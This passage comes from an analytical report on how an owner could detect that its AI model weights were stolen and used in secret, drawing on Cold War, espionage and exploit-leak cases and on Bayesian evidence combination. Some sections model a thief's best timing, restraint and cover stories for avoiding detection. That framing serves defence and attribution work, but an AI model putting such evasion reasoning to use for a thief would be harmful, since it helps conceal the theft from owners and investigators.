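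The copy had Soviet engines and guns, and engineers had to recalculate many parts because Soviet factories produced sheet metal in metric thicknesses. Despite these differences, the aircraft's shape was enough to reveal the resemblance.

If a thief published stolen weights, their owner would recognise them about as easily as observers recognised the bomber. Identifying a stolen model that someone runs in secret is more like identifying the bomber only from the craters its bombs left.

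### Hacking tools that reappeared in other hands

Hacking tools are closer to model weights because both are files. A thief can copy them without removing the originals, alter the copies and pass them on. Many hacking tools contain an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software.

Between August 2016 and April 2017, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published tools from the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Symantec's *Buckeye* shows that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had some of these tools before they were published. On 31 March 2016, Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of one of them, DoublePulsar, which gives an attacker a hidden way into a Windows computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

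The dates rule out the Shadow Brokers' release as the source of Buckeye's first copy. Buckeye's copy could also attack newer versions of Windows than the published one, which supports the same conclusion. Buckeye installed its copy with its own tool, which used a flaw unknown to Microsoft. Symantec reported that flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, so Symantec had found the tool by then, about two and a half years after the first known attack. The public learned of the case in May 2019, when Axios published *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

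Symantec could not establish how Buckeye had obtained the tools. It thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack. It considered a break-in at an Equation Group server, or a leak by an insider, less well supported by the evidence. Rebuilding a tool from traffic is similar to distilling a model, because in both cases the copier learns from the original's output without having the owner's files.

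Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but somebody kept using the tools until at least September 2018. The latest sample of Buckeye's own tool dates from 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

### Six years to recognise a copy

The case of Jian shows more clearly how outsiders can notice an attack and still misunderstand where the tool came from. Jian is an exploit that gives an attacker who already has limited access to a Windows computer full control of it. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught it in use and reported it to Microsoft. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the flaw that Jian exploited and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group, APT31. Microsoft was right about who was using Jian, but its attribution left the impression that APT31 had also developed it.

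*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) showed that Jian was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit dating from 2013 or earlier. A date stamp inside Jian suggests that APT31 had built its version by 27 October 2014. Counting from that date, the attack became known after about 29 months and the copying after more than six years.

Two groups can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities that the flaw did not require:

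- Both exploits used the same arbitrary values, including a window named "h" and a string of two characters that made no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.
- Both arranged a set of fake objects in memory in almost exactly the same way, although other arrangements would have worked.
- Jian collected details about the victim's version of Windows in nearly the same format as the Equation Group's tools, including some details that it never used.

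The two-character string alone is strong evidence. If each character were equally likely to take any of 65,536 values, two developers would choose the same pair about once in 4 billion tries. The real probability is higher because the same bytes also form a common fragment of machine code, which a developer might have picked deliberately, but that would not explain the other matches.

Itkin and Cohen used Jian's mistakes to work out who had copied whom, which these similarities alone do not show. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to write such code, because EpMe shared some of its parts with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's developers had apparently kept it without knowing what it was for. They had also introduced an error by changing only part of a numbering scheme, and had mislabelled the flaw an "overflow".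 The leftover code was an accidental canary, like the bamboo characters that exposed Llama3-V.

Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the actual files. The evidence established copying, but not how APT31 got the files. APT31 could have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or another network that APT31 was watching, or it could have taken them by attacking the Equation Group's own systems.

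Outsiders could not have made the comparison until the Shadow Brokers published the original in April 2017, and nearly four more years passed before Itkin and Cohen made it. The NSA had its own files throughout and may have recognised the copy much sooner. The dates for Jian and Buckeye are therefore upper limits, because someone could have noticed privately years earlier.

### The insider at Trenchant

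Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. In April 2022 one of its managers, Peter Williams, offered to sell one to Operation Zero, a Russian broker of such tools. Over the next three years he agreed contracts worth more than $4 million for eight stolen components, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

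In October 2024, 30 months after Williams first approached the broker, Trenchant learned from the FBI that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company confirmed that a seller outside the United States was offering one of its components, then opened an investigation. Williams, who had just become general manager, oversaw the person in charge of it.

Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that the inquiry found no break-in to the secure network, only that a former employee had improperly used the internet on a device that should have been offline. This was consistent with what had happened, because Williams was an authorised user and had copied the files onto a portable drive. Meanwhile, Trenchant dismissed a developer whom it apparently suspected of stealing Chrome browser exploits. The developer denied it, saying he had worked only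 on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones.

Williams removed details that pointed to himself or Trenchant before sending the code. He later recognised code he had written in use by a South Korean broker, but still sold at least one more component. An original author may recognise a copy that others would miss, but Williams had a strong reason to keep quiet because he had sold the code himself.

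On 6 August 2025, 40 months after the first contact, FBI agents confronted Williams with contracts, records of cryptocurrency payments and evidence of anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. The stolen code had started the investigation, but investigators identified him from the paperwork. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* confirms his guilty plea in October 2025 and his admission that the thefts had cost the company $35 million.

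Less is known about what the buyers did with the tools. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that, according to the US Treasury, Operation Zero sold them to "at least one unauthorized user". Nobody has publicly tied a particular attack to any of the eight components.

The most likely candidate is Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three users during 2025:

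| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance company | A few selected targets |
| Summer 2025 | Suspected Russian spies | iPhone users visiting Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Visitors to fake financial websites |

Google could link these users because all three sent the same code to victims' phones. The criminals once deployed a version meant for testing, which exposed the developers' internal names for the exploits. The kit's exploits came with careful notes in native English, while the programs that then stole cryptocurrency logged their activity in Chinese. This suggests that different people made the two parts, though it does not show whether the criminals stole the exploits or bought them.

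Google did not name Coruna's developer and considered it unclear how the kit had spread. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. A researcher named Cole, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, judged from the code that it was very likely a US government tool. If both accounts are right, Coruna came from the company Williams stole from. But it could have leaked another way, such as through a legitimate customer, so it is not a confirmed reuse of what Williams sold.

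### How the Allies hid their reading of Enigma

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose settings they changed regularly. In 1931 Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, began selling documents about the machine to French intelligence. France passed them to Poland, where the mathematician Marian Rejewski used them to work out the machine's internal wiring in December 1932. The Poles shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. During the war, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park and their allies read a huge number of German messages.

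Using a decrypted message could reveal that the code had been broken, because a fleet that keeps turning up in the right place must be getting information from somewhere. The Allies therefore tried to provide another explanation for each success. If a message revealed the route of a supply convoy to North Africa, the British would often fly a reconnaissance plane over the ships before attacking them. The crew would see the plane and report that it had found them. The British also let very few people see the decrypts, and early in the war they disguised some of them as reports from a spy called Boniface.

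This made each attack almost useless as evidence of codebreaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plane appeared before 95% of the attacks that relied on decrypts and 90% of those that did not. Seeing a plane before an attack would then have a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. But the disguise could not hide the number of successful attacks, so the Allies sometimes held back. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them to avoid suspicion, but British warships came across both by chance.

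In September 1941 a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where German submarines had arranged to meet. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected that the British were reading the German navy's cipher. Erhard Maertens, head of the navy's communications service, investigated and concluded that the cipher was secure. Another inquiry in 1943 reached the same conclusion.

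The investigators had several reasons to blame something else. They thought Enigma had too many possible settings for anyone to search regularly. They accepted that the enemy might capture a machine and its list of settings, but that would help only until the list expired. The other explanations were also partly true. The Allies did locate submarines by their radio signals, and in February 1943 the Germans recovered an advanced British radar from a bomber that crashed near Rotterdam. German codebreakers could read Allied reports of submarine positions, but these seemed consistent with radio direction finding and radar.

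Maertens also had a conflict of interest, because the service under investigation was his own. Trenchant made a worse version of this mistake when it let the thief oversee the inquiry. An AI developer that asks its own security team whether its weights have leaked should expect a similar bias, even if everyone on the team is honest.

Precautions achieved more than the inquiries. In February 1942, Germany's Atlantic submarines switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read their messages for most of the year. The change worked even though Germany had not established that anyone was reading the old cipher.

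### How far the comparison with weights goes

| Case | How stolen weights are similar | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Private research may continue for years before a visible result | A nuclear test releases fallout that outsiders can collect |
| Tu-4 | Anyone with access to the weights can see the design | A model that someone runs in secret shows only outputs |
| Buckeye and Jian | A file is easy to copy, alter and pass on | An attacker sends an exploit to the victim's machine, where defenders can capture it |
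| Trenchant | An authorised employee may copy the file without breaking in | Exploits stop working on devices whose software has been fixed |
| Enigma | A thief can use the secret only where another explanation is plausible | Germany could change the cipher, but an owner cannot change a stolen copy |

The hacking cases are too encouraging as a guide to stolen weights, because weights stay on the thief's servers. Itkin and Cohen could compare odd strings and leftover code because a defender had obtained a copy of Jian. The victim of an attack by a stolen model has only a record of what the model did, and such a record was not enough for Hugging Face to identify the model that attacked it. A similar attack with stolen weights could therefore take longer to trace than Jian did.

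The owner of an AI model has an advantage over the outsiders who investigated Jian, because it already has the original and would not have to wait for a leak like the Shadow Brokers' to compare it with a suspected copy. But this helps only if the owner can obtain the suspect model's weights or query the model, and if someone thinks to make the comparison.

The Allies had to hide their codebreaking because Germany could end it by changing the machine, and a seller of exploits loses the product when the software's maker fixes the flaw. But a stolen model keeps working after its owner discovers the theft, and it gradually loses value as newer models appear, which gives the thief a reason to use it soon. Fear of exposure should therefore restrain a model thief less than it restrained the Allies, unless the thief expects sanctions or retaliation, or hopes to steal the next model in the same way.

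The copy itself revealed its origin in only two of the six cases, the Tu-4 and Jian. Fuchs and Williams confessed after investigators had found telegrams or payment records, and Enigma became widely known because people who had worked on the secret wrote about it. If a stolen model runs only in private, outsiders have no copy to examine, so messages, payments and people who know about the theft would be more likely than the model's outputs to establish that it happened.

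## How long could a careful thief use stolen weights unnoticed?

The Allies hid their ability to read Enigma messages partly by choosing when to act on them. Someone with stolen weights can also choose when to use them, but has less time because other developers' models will soon match the stolen one.

### When to use a secret capability

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this choice for someone who has a secret way into a target's computers. Using the secret may reveal it, but waiting gives the target time to fix the flaw. The model has three main quantities:

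- **Stakes (s)** are what the holder would gain by using the secret now. The holder knows today's stakes, but only the probabilities of future ones.
- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the secret will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it now.

The holder chooses a threshold, T, and uses the secret whenever the stakes are at least that high. The secret's value, V, is then:

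V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Here G(T) is the average gain when the holder acts, and w is a discount for gains that come a year later. The first part of the sum covers years in which the holder acts, and the second covers years in which the holder waits. V is on both sides because a secret that survives the year is worth as much as it was before. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

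Suppose that a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. If the holder acts on a roll of 3 or more:

- Chance of acting in a given year: 4/6 = 0.67
- Average gain when acting: (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4.5
- Value: 3.0 / (0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77

A threshold of 2 gives 5.75, a threshold of 4 gives 5.43, and a threshold of 6 gives 2.94. The holder should therefore ignore a 1 or a 2 and act on anything higher.

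The holder has more reason to wait when persistence is higher, because less is lost by waiting. Higher stealth favours using the secret sooner, because the holder can probably use it again. In the example, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the faces of the die were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder should wait for a stake of at least 8.

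### Why a thief should use weights early

Because stolen weights never stop working, "survive" has to mean here that the stolen model is still better than anything people can download.

By that definition, persistence is low. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. An average wait of four months corresponds to a 25% chance each month that an open-weight model catches up, so the chance that the stolen model is still ahead after a year is 0.75^12, or about 3%.

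Software flaws stay useful much longer than stolen weights. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of two web browsers in which other people rediscovered only 3–5% of the known flaws within three years, which implies a persistence of 98–99% a year. That figure is probably lower now that AI helps people look for flaws. A state can save an exploit in case of war, but a stolen model saved for two years will probably be no better than one that anyone can download for free.

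Stealth is harder to define for weights. The model still works after discovery, but discovery may bring sanctions, and Banerjee points out that developers would tighten their security, so a thief might get only one chance. Stealth also affects when the thief should use the model. With monthly steps and a monthly persistence of 0.75, the best threshold on the die is 3 if using the model halves the chance of keeping the advantage. If using it lowers that chance only slightly, to 0.70, the thief should act every month, whatever the stakes.

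The second case seems closer to the truth for a thief who doesn't fear retaliation and doesn't expect to steal again. A thief who can return for each new model has more to lose, so they should be more careful.

The model simplifies by assuming that a secret either works or doesn't. A stolen AI model loses its advantage gradually, and faster on some tasks than others. The thief may also use a short lead to develop something more durable, such as better training methods, whose effects would appear only after the stolen model was no longer ahead.

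### How long the lead lasts

The estimated lag between closed and open-weight models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one unless the closed model was significantly better, which gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would lengthen the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the ECI, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

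The gap also changes with each release. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

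These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. A stolen model could therefore remain better at real work for months after an open-weight model had matched its scores on public benchmarks.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI also found that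 GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model at hacking, but a six-month-old one overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a slightly longer estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3.

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
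| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. In September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as having a similar ability to build complete exploits.

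Most of these lags are measured from the closed model's release, but a thief could steal the weights before then. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February. Someone who stole it that day would have had it for less than seven months before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. That is probably close to the longest lead in hacking that a thief could have had with that model.

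### When high skill stops being evidence

The lag also limits how long an attacker's skill is useful evidence for analysts, because once anyone can download an equally capable model, that skill barely narrows the list of suspects.

The browser tests show how quickly this can happen. In July 2026, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed to run its own code in the government testers' Chrome tasks. By November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working from published fixes that had not yet reached users. The tests used different browsers and methods, so the comparison is loose, but an attack of this kind by someone without access to a closed model would have been much more surprising in July than in November.

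The likelihood ratio can change a lot. In the invented example of an unaided attack on a well-defended network, the ratio was 10, because 30% of states with a stolen model and 3% of those without one would carry out such an attack. Suppose an equally good open-weight model then appears, and the 3% rises to 25%. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the same attack raises a 2% probability of theft to only 2.4%, instead of 17%.

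Analysts should therefore compare an attack with the models available on the day it happened, not on the day they examine it. An intrusion from March that comes to light in December can still be informative if the victim kept dated records, because newer models weaken only the evidence from attacks that happen after their release.

### How many operations before exposure?

Suppose that each operation has the same probability, p, of exposing the theft, and that one operation's result does not affect another's. The probability that the theft is still hidden after n operations is:

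(1 − p)^n

The median is the number of operations at which this falls to one half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 2%, the answer is about 34. The table also shows the chance of exposure for a thief who carries out one operation a week for 17 weeks, about as long as the four-month lead:

| Chance of exposure per operation | Median number of operations | Operations for a 90% chance of exposure | Chance of exposure in 17 weekly operations |
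|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 346 | 1,150 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 459 | 8% |
| 2% | 34 | 114 | 29% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 58% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 83% |

If each operation has a 2% chance of exposing the thief, one who acts once a week will probably still be hidden when the lead runs out. A thief who acts every day will carry out about 120 operations in that time and has roughly a 91% chance of being exposed.

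None of these rates was measured. The right rate also depends on what counts as exposure, because a victim can discover an attack without learning that a stolen model carried it out. If victims notice 20% of operations and investigators recognise the stolen model in 10% of those, the exposure rate is 2%. If they recognise it in only 1%, the rate falls to 0.2% and the median number of operations before exposure rises from 34 to 346. The lower rate may be more realistic for attacks, since Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the July intrusion.

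Operations are not independent either, so exposures tend to come in bursts. A thief who reuses the same servers or harness leaves the same traces each time, so one discovery can lead investigators to many earlier operations. A discovery also makes targets more watchful. Axelrod and Iliev note that operators of other industrial systems had to take the threat seriously after the discovery of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

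Uncertainty about the thief's skill makes long delays more likely. Suppose that half of all thieves are careful, with a 0.2% chance of exposure per operation, and half are careless, with a 3.8% chance. The average chance is 2%, but the median time to exposure is about 57 operations, compared with 34 if every thief had a 2% chance. After 114 operations, 40% of the thieves are still hidden, rather than 10%. Most of those left are the careful ones, so the longer a thief goes undiscovered, the longer an analyst should expect the thief to remain so.

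### Likely times for each use

The estimates below cover the time from first use until someone outside the thief's organisation has good reason to suspect that stolen weights are being used. They are rough judgements, and some rest on much less evidence than others.

| Use | Likely time | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Days to weeks after release | Cases of undisclosed copies |
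| Cyber operations | Many months to years, possibly never | Cases for noticing attacks, reasoning for recognising the model |
| Influence operations | Years, possibly never | Mostly reasoning |
| Internal research | Years, possibly never | Reasoning |

The estimate for products has the best support, because outsiders exposed all four of the well-documented copies within about a week of release. A disguised copy of a model that only its owner could recognise might go unnoticed for months.

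As evidence of how long cyberattacks go unnoticed, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for those that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. That is longer than any of the lags above, so a typical attack would outlast the stolen model's lead. Detection times vary widely, though. Stuxnet escaped detection for 17 months, while the oil company Saudi Aramco promptly noticed an Iranian attack that spread to 30,000 of its workstations, and finished cleaning up within four days. These figures predate AI agents, which may be easier to detect than human attackers, or may finish faster, before anyone looks.

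After noticing an attack, investigators would still have to trace it to the stolen model, which nobody has yet publicly done for any attack. Investigators took years to recognise stolen hacking tools even when they had a copy. They would usually not have a copy of the model used in an attack, so they could realistically never find out that it was stolen.

Outsiders may quickly expose the accounts used in an influence operation without learning anything about the model. Free models can write adequate propaganda, so few investigators would ask whether the model was stolen.

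Internal research produces no public text or victims, so any estimate of how long it could go unnoticed depends on what else might reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that secret AI research looks harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests checking financial records for signs of chip rentals and hiring, interviewing researchers and the people close to them, and giving whistleblowers secure channels.

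Even a large facility might escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though one of the larger size would be difficult to hide. Of 20.2 million chips produced, the paper traces 15.7 million to an owner and suggests many of the rest are traceable, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Ten thousand H100s have about as much computing power as 600 of the two-server installations that could each run a leading model. An established AI developer would not need a hidden facility, since it could run the stolen model alongside its own models.

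Experts disagree about covert projects even after studying them at length. In *additional research for plan a*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain about its modelling. The estimate of "years" for internal research is therefore a guess more about when a person talks or a payment comes to light than about when the effects become visible.

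For every use except a public product, then, the stolen model's lead will probably run out before anyone recognises the theft.

### Restraint and cover stories

Restraint lengthens all of these times. Stuxnet could have destroyed Iran's centrifuges outright, but it damaged them by speeding them up in short bursts, and it hid the changes from the control panel. As a result, it affected only about a fifth of them, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by about six months.

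A model thief loses more by holding back than someone with a longer-lasting secret would, because postponed operations would be worth less. If each operation carries a 2% chance of exposure, moving from weekly to monthly operations would cut the chance of exposure during a four-month lead from 29% to 8%, but the thief would also give up three-quarters of the operations.

A plausible cover story also helps a thief, if the timing fits. In September 2010, Japan detained a Chinese captain after a collision near disputed islands. Two weeks later, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China never acknowledged a political purpose, but few people doubted that it had one. Japan released the captain within three days of the export halt, and importing countries then invested in other sources of supply.

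A model thief has a similar problem with timing. It can believably claim to have used an open-weight model only once a good enough one exists, and by then the stolen model has lost most of its advantage. The thief could give other explanations, such as a new training method or a rented account, and these could be more convincing from a developer with a strong record than from an unknown company.

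A thief's restraint also makes quiet periods hard to interpret. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be waiting for a better moment. The wait should be shorter with stolen weights, but a thief who uses the model only for research may never need to do anything defenders could see.

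## How much confidence can several weak signs give together?

An analyst who suspects theft will usually have several signs, each of which could have an ordinary explanation. Together, the signs can support a much stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, unless a single ordinary explanation accounts for them all.

### Multiplying the ratios

If the signs are independent, the analyst can multiply the starting odds by each sign's likelihood ratio. Signs are independent here if, once the analyst knows whether a theft happened, seeing one sign doesn't change the chance of seeing the others.

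Suppose a rival's new model shows a jump in capability (a ratio of 2), sometimes gives the name of the owner's model as its own (1.2), and matches the owner's model in a provenance test (50). These ratios and the starting probability of 2% are invented, though published trials of provenance tests suggest ratios of at least 50 for unrelated models.

| Evidence so far | Odds of theft | Probability of theft |
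|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| Capability jump | 4 to 98 | 4% |
| Wrong name | 4.8 to 98 | 5% |
| Provenance match | 240 to 98 | 71% |

The test provides most of the evidence. On its own it would have raised the probability to 51%, and it would take six independent signs as strong as the jump to have the same effect.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Starting probability | After the jump and the name | After the provenance match |
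|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 38% |
| 2% | 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 21% | 93% |
| 20% | 38% | 97% |

A start-up with no known history of hacking might belong near the top of this table, and an intelligence service that the owner has caught in its network might belong near the bottom. Given the same three signs, theft is still fairly improbable for the start-up but almost certain for the intelligence service.

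The calculation should also include checks that find nothing, because leaving them out will overestimate the chance of theft. For example, if the rival's model lacked the hacking skill of the owner's model, the invented ratio of 1/16 used earlier for that result would lower the estimate from 71% to 13%.

### Signs with the same cause

Distillation can produce both a capability jump and a writing style like the owner's. Suppose that one in five comparable developers without stolen weights has distilled the owner's model, and that the signs appear this often:

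| Sign | With stolen weights | With distillation | With neither | Likelihood ratio for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 80% | 80% | 30% | 2 |
| Similar style | 80% | 80% | 5% | 4 |

Multiplying the two ratios counts some of the evidence twice. It gives 8, which would raise a 2% probability of theft to 14%. Of the developers without stolen weights, 20% are distillers, but the share is 40% among those that have just made a jump. A similar style is therefore weaker evidence of theft after a jump. Its ratio falls from 4 to about 2.3, and the correct probability is 8.5%.

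The error grows with each additional sign of this kind. With a third sign, as common as the similar style, simple multiplication would give a probability of 40%, but the correct figure is 9%. However many such signs the analyst collects, their combined ratio can't exceed 5, because one in five developers without stolen weights would show them as readily as a thief would.

The 71% in the first example has the same flaw, since distillers are also more likely than others to release a model that gives the wrong name. The provenance test may have it as well, because nobody has published how often distilled models match. A better calculation treats distillation as a separate explanation. The figures below reuse the invented 30% for distilled models that match, and assume that the signs are independent within each row:

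| Explanation | Starting probability | Jump | Wrong name | Provenance match | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 2% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Distillation | 19.6% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Neither | 78.4% | 30% | 3% | 1.8% | 1% |

The probability of theft is now 9% instead of 71%, even though each sign's likelihood ratio for theft versus an unrelated developer is at least as high as before. If only 3% of distilled models matched, the probability of theft would be 48%. Measuring the share of distilled models that match would therefore probably help more than finding another weak sign.

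### Looking for evidence against each explanation

Intelligence analysts have a less mathematical way to avoid this mistake, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and sets aside evidence that fits them equally well. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

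For a suspicious model, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Finding | Independent progress | Distillation | Directly copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Style like the owner's | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Close resemblance to a model the owner never released | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Correct reply to a secret canary phrase | Almost impossible | Almost impossible | Fits |
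| Different number of layers | Fits | Fits | Almost impossible |

The jump drops out at once, because it fits every explanation.

Theft is hard to test this way because a determined analyst can make it fit almost anything. If the suspect model differs from the stolen one in style, the analyst can say the thief retrained it, and if it has a different number of layers, that the thief distilled the stolen model in private. Both are possible, but each added assumption makes the explanation less probable before any evidence is considered. If the probability of theft is 2% and 10% of thieves would distil in private, the probability of theft with private distillation is only 0.2%. Before examining the evidence, it helps to write down which findings would count against theft.

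### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission reported on the failure in March 2005. According to The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*, the commission described how plausible hypotheses "hardened into firm assertions of fact", while leading analysts accepted supporting data at face value.

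The best-known example concerns aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Slate's *The Big Idea* recounts that analysts at the CIA and the Defense Department thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while analysts at the Energy Department disagreed. The tubes turned out to be for ordinary artillery rockets. Iraq had a reason to buy them whether or not it had a nuclear programme, so the purchase was much weaker evidence of centrifuges than the CIA believed.

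The commission found a subtler mistake in the analysis of satellite pictures. Analysts saw more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites and took it as a sign of renewed production, but the satellites had been photographing those sites more often, which could have explained the increase. An AI developer could make the same mistake after a break-in. Once it starts searching for copies of its model, it will find more suspicious products, even if nobody took the weights.

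Several reports can also come from a single source. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came largely from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. If several officials and newspapers report that a company is using stolen weights, an analyst needs to find out whether they all heard it from the same person.

The commission blamed poor analysis and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' conclusions. Slate thought the commission's own account showed that it had. The disagreement matters for AI because analytical methods offer little protection if a government has already decided whom to blame. Officials may well face such pressure when the suspect is a foreign competitor, as with the White House's accusation against Moonshot.

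### Stating probability and confidence separately

The October 2002 estimate also used levels of confidence without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well the agencies expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 the government put this into practice with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive's later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. It gives analysts two sets of terms for probability:

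| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. The directive forbids analysts from putting a level of confidence and a degree of probability in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

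The provenance test shows why they need both. If the test recognises 90% of copies, a ratio of 50 requires a false positive rate of 1.8%. But if investigators have tried the test on only 50 unrelated models and none matched, the false positive rate could still be about 6%. That would lower the ratio to 15 and the probability in the first example from 71% to 42%. In the directive's terms, theft would go from "likely" to "unlikely" without any new evidence about the suspect.

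A careful report on that example might read: "The company is probably using stolen weights. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we do not know how often the test matches distilled models." The report should also state which new findings would change the judgement. ODNI asks for this, and for an explanation of what would follow if a key assumption proved wrong. It also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so "we cannot tell" is not always an acceptable answer.

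### What could corroborate a suspicion

The most useful corroboration comes from evidence that isn't prone to the same errors as the tests. Distillation can cause a false match in a style comparison and perhaps in a provenance test, but it wouldn't explain evidence that a file of weights had left the owner's network.

If the owner investigates a possible break-in, network records might show a large transfer from the machines that store the weights, or that an employee's account opened files the employee didn't need for work. Suppose such a trace is 20 times as probable if the weights were stolen as under any other explanation. Finding it would raise the 9% probability from the three-way comparison to 67%. The records can also date the theft and suggest who did it, but they can't show that anyone later used the weights. Finding no such trace is reassuring only if the records are complete and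 the thief could not have altered them.

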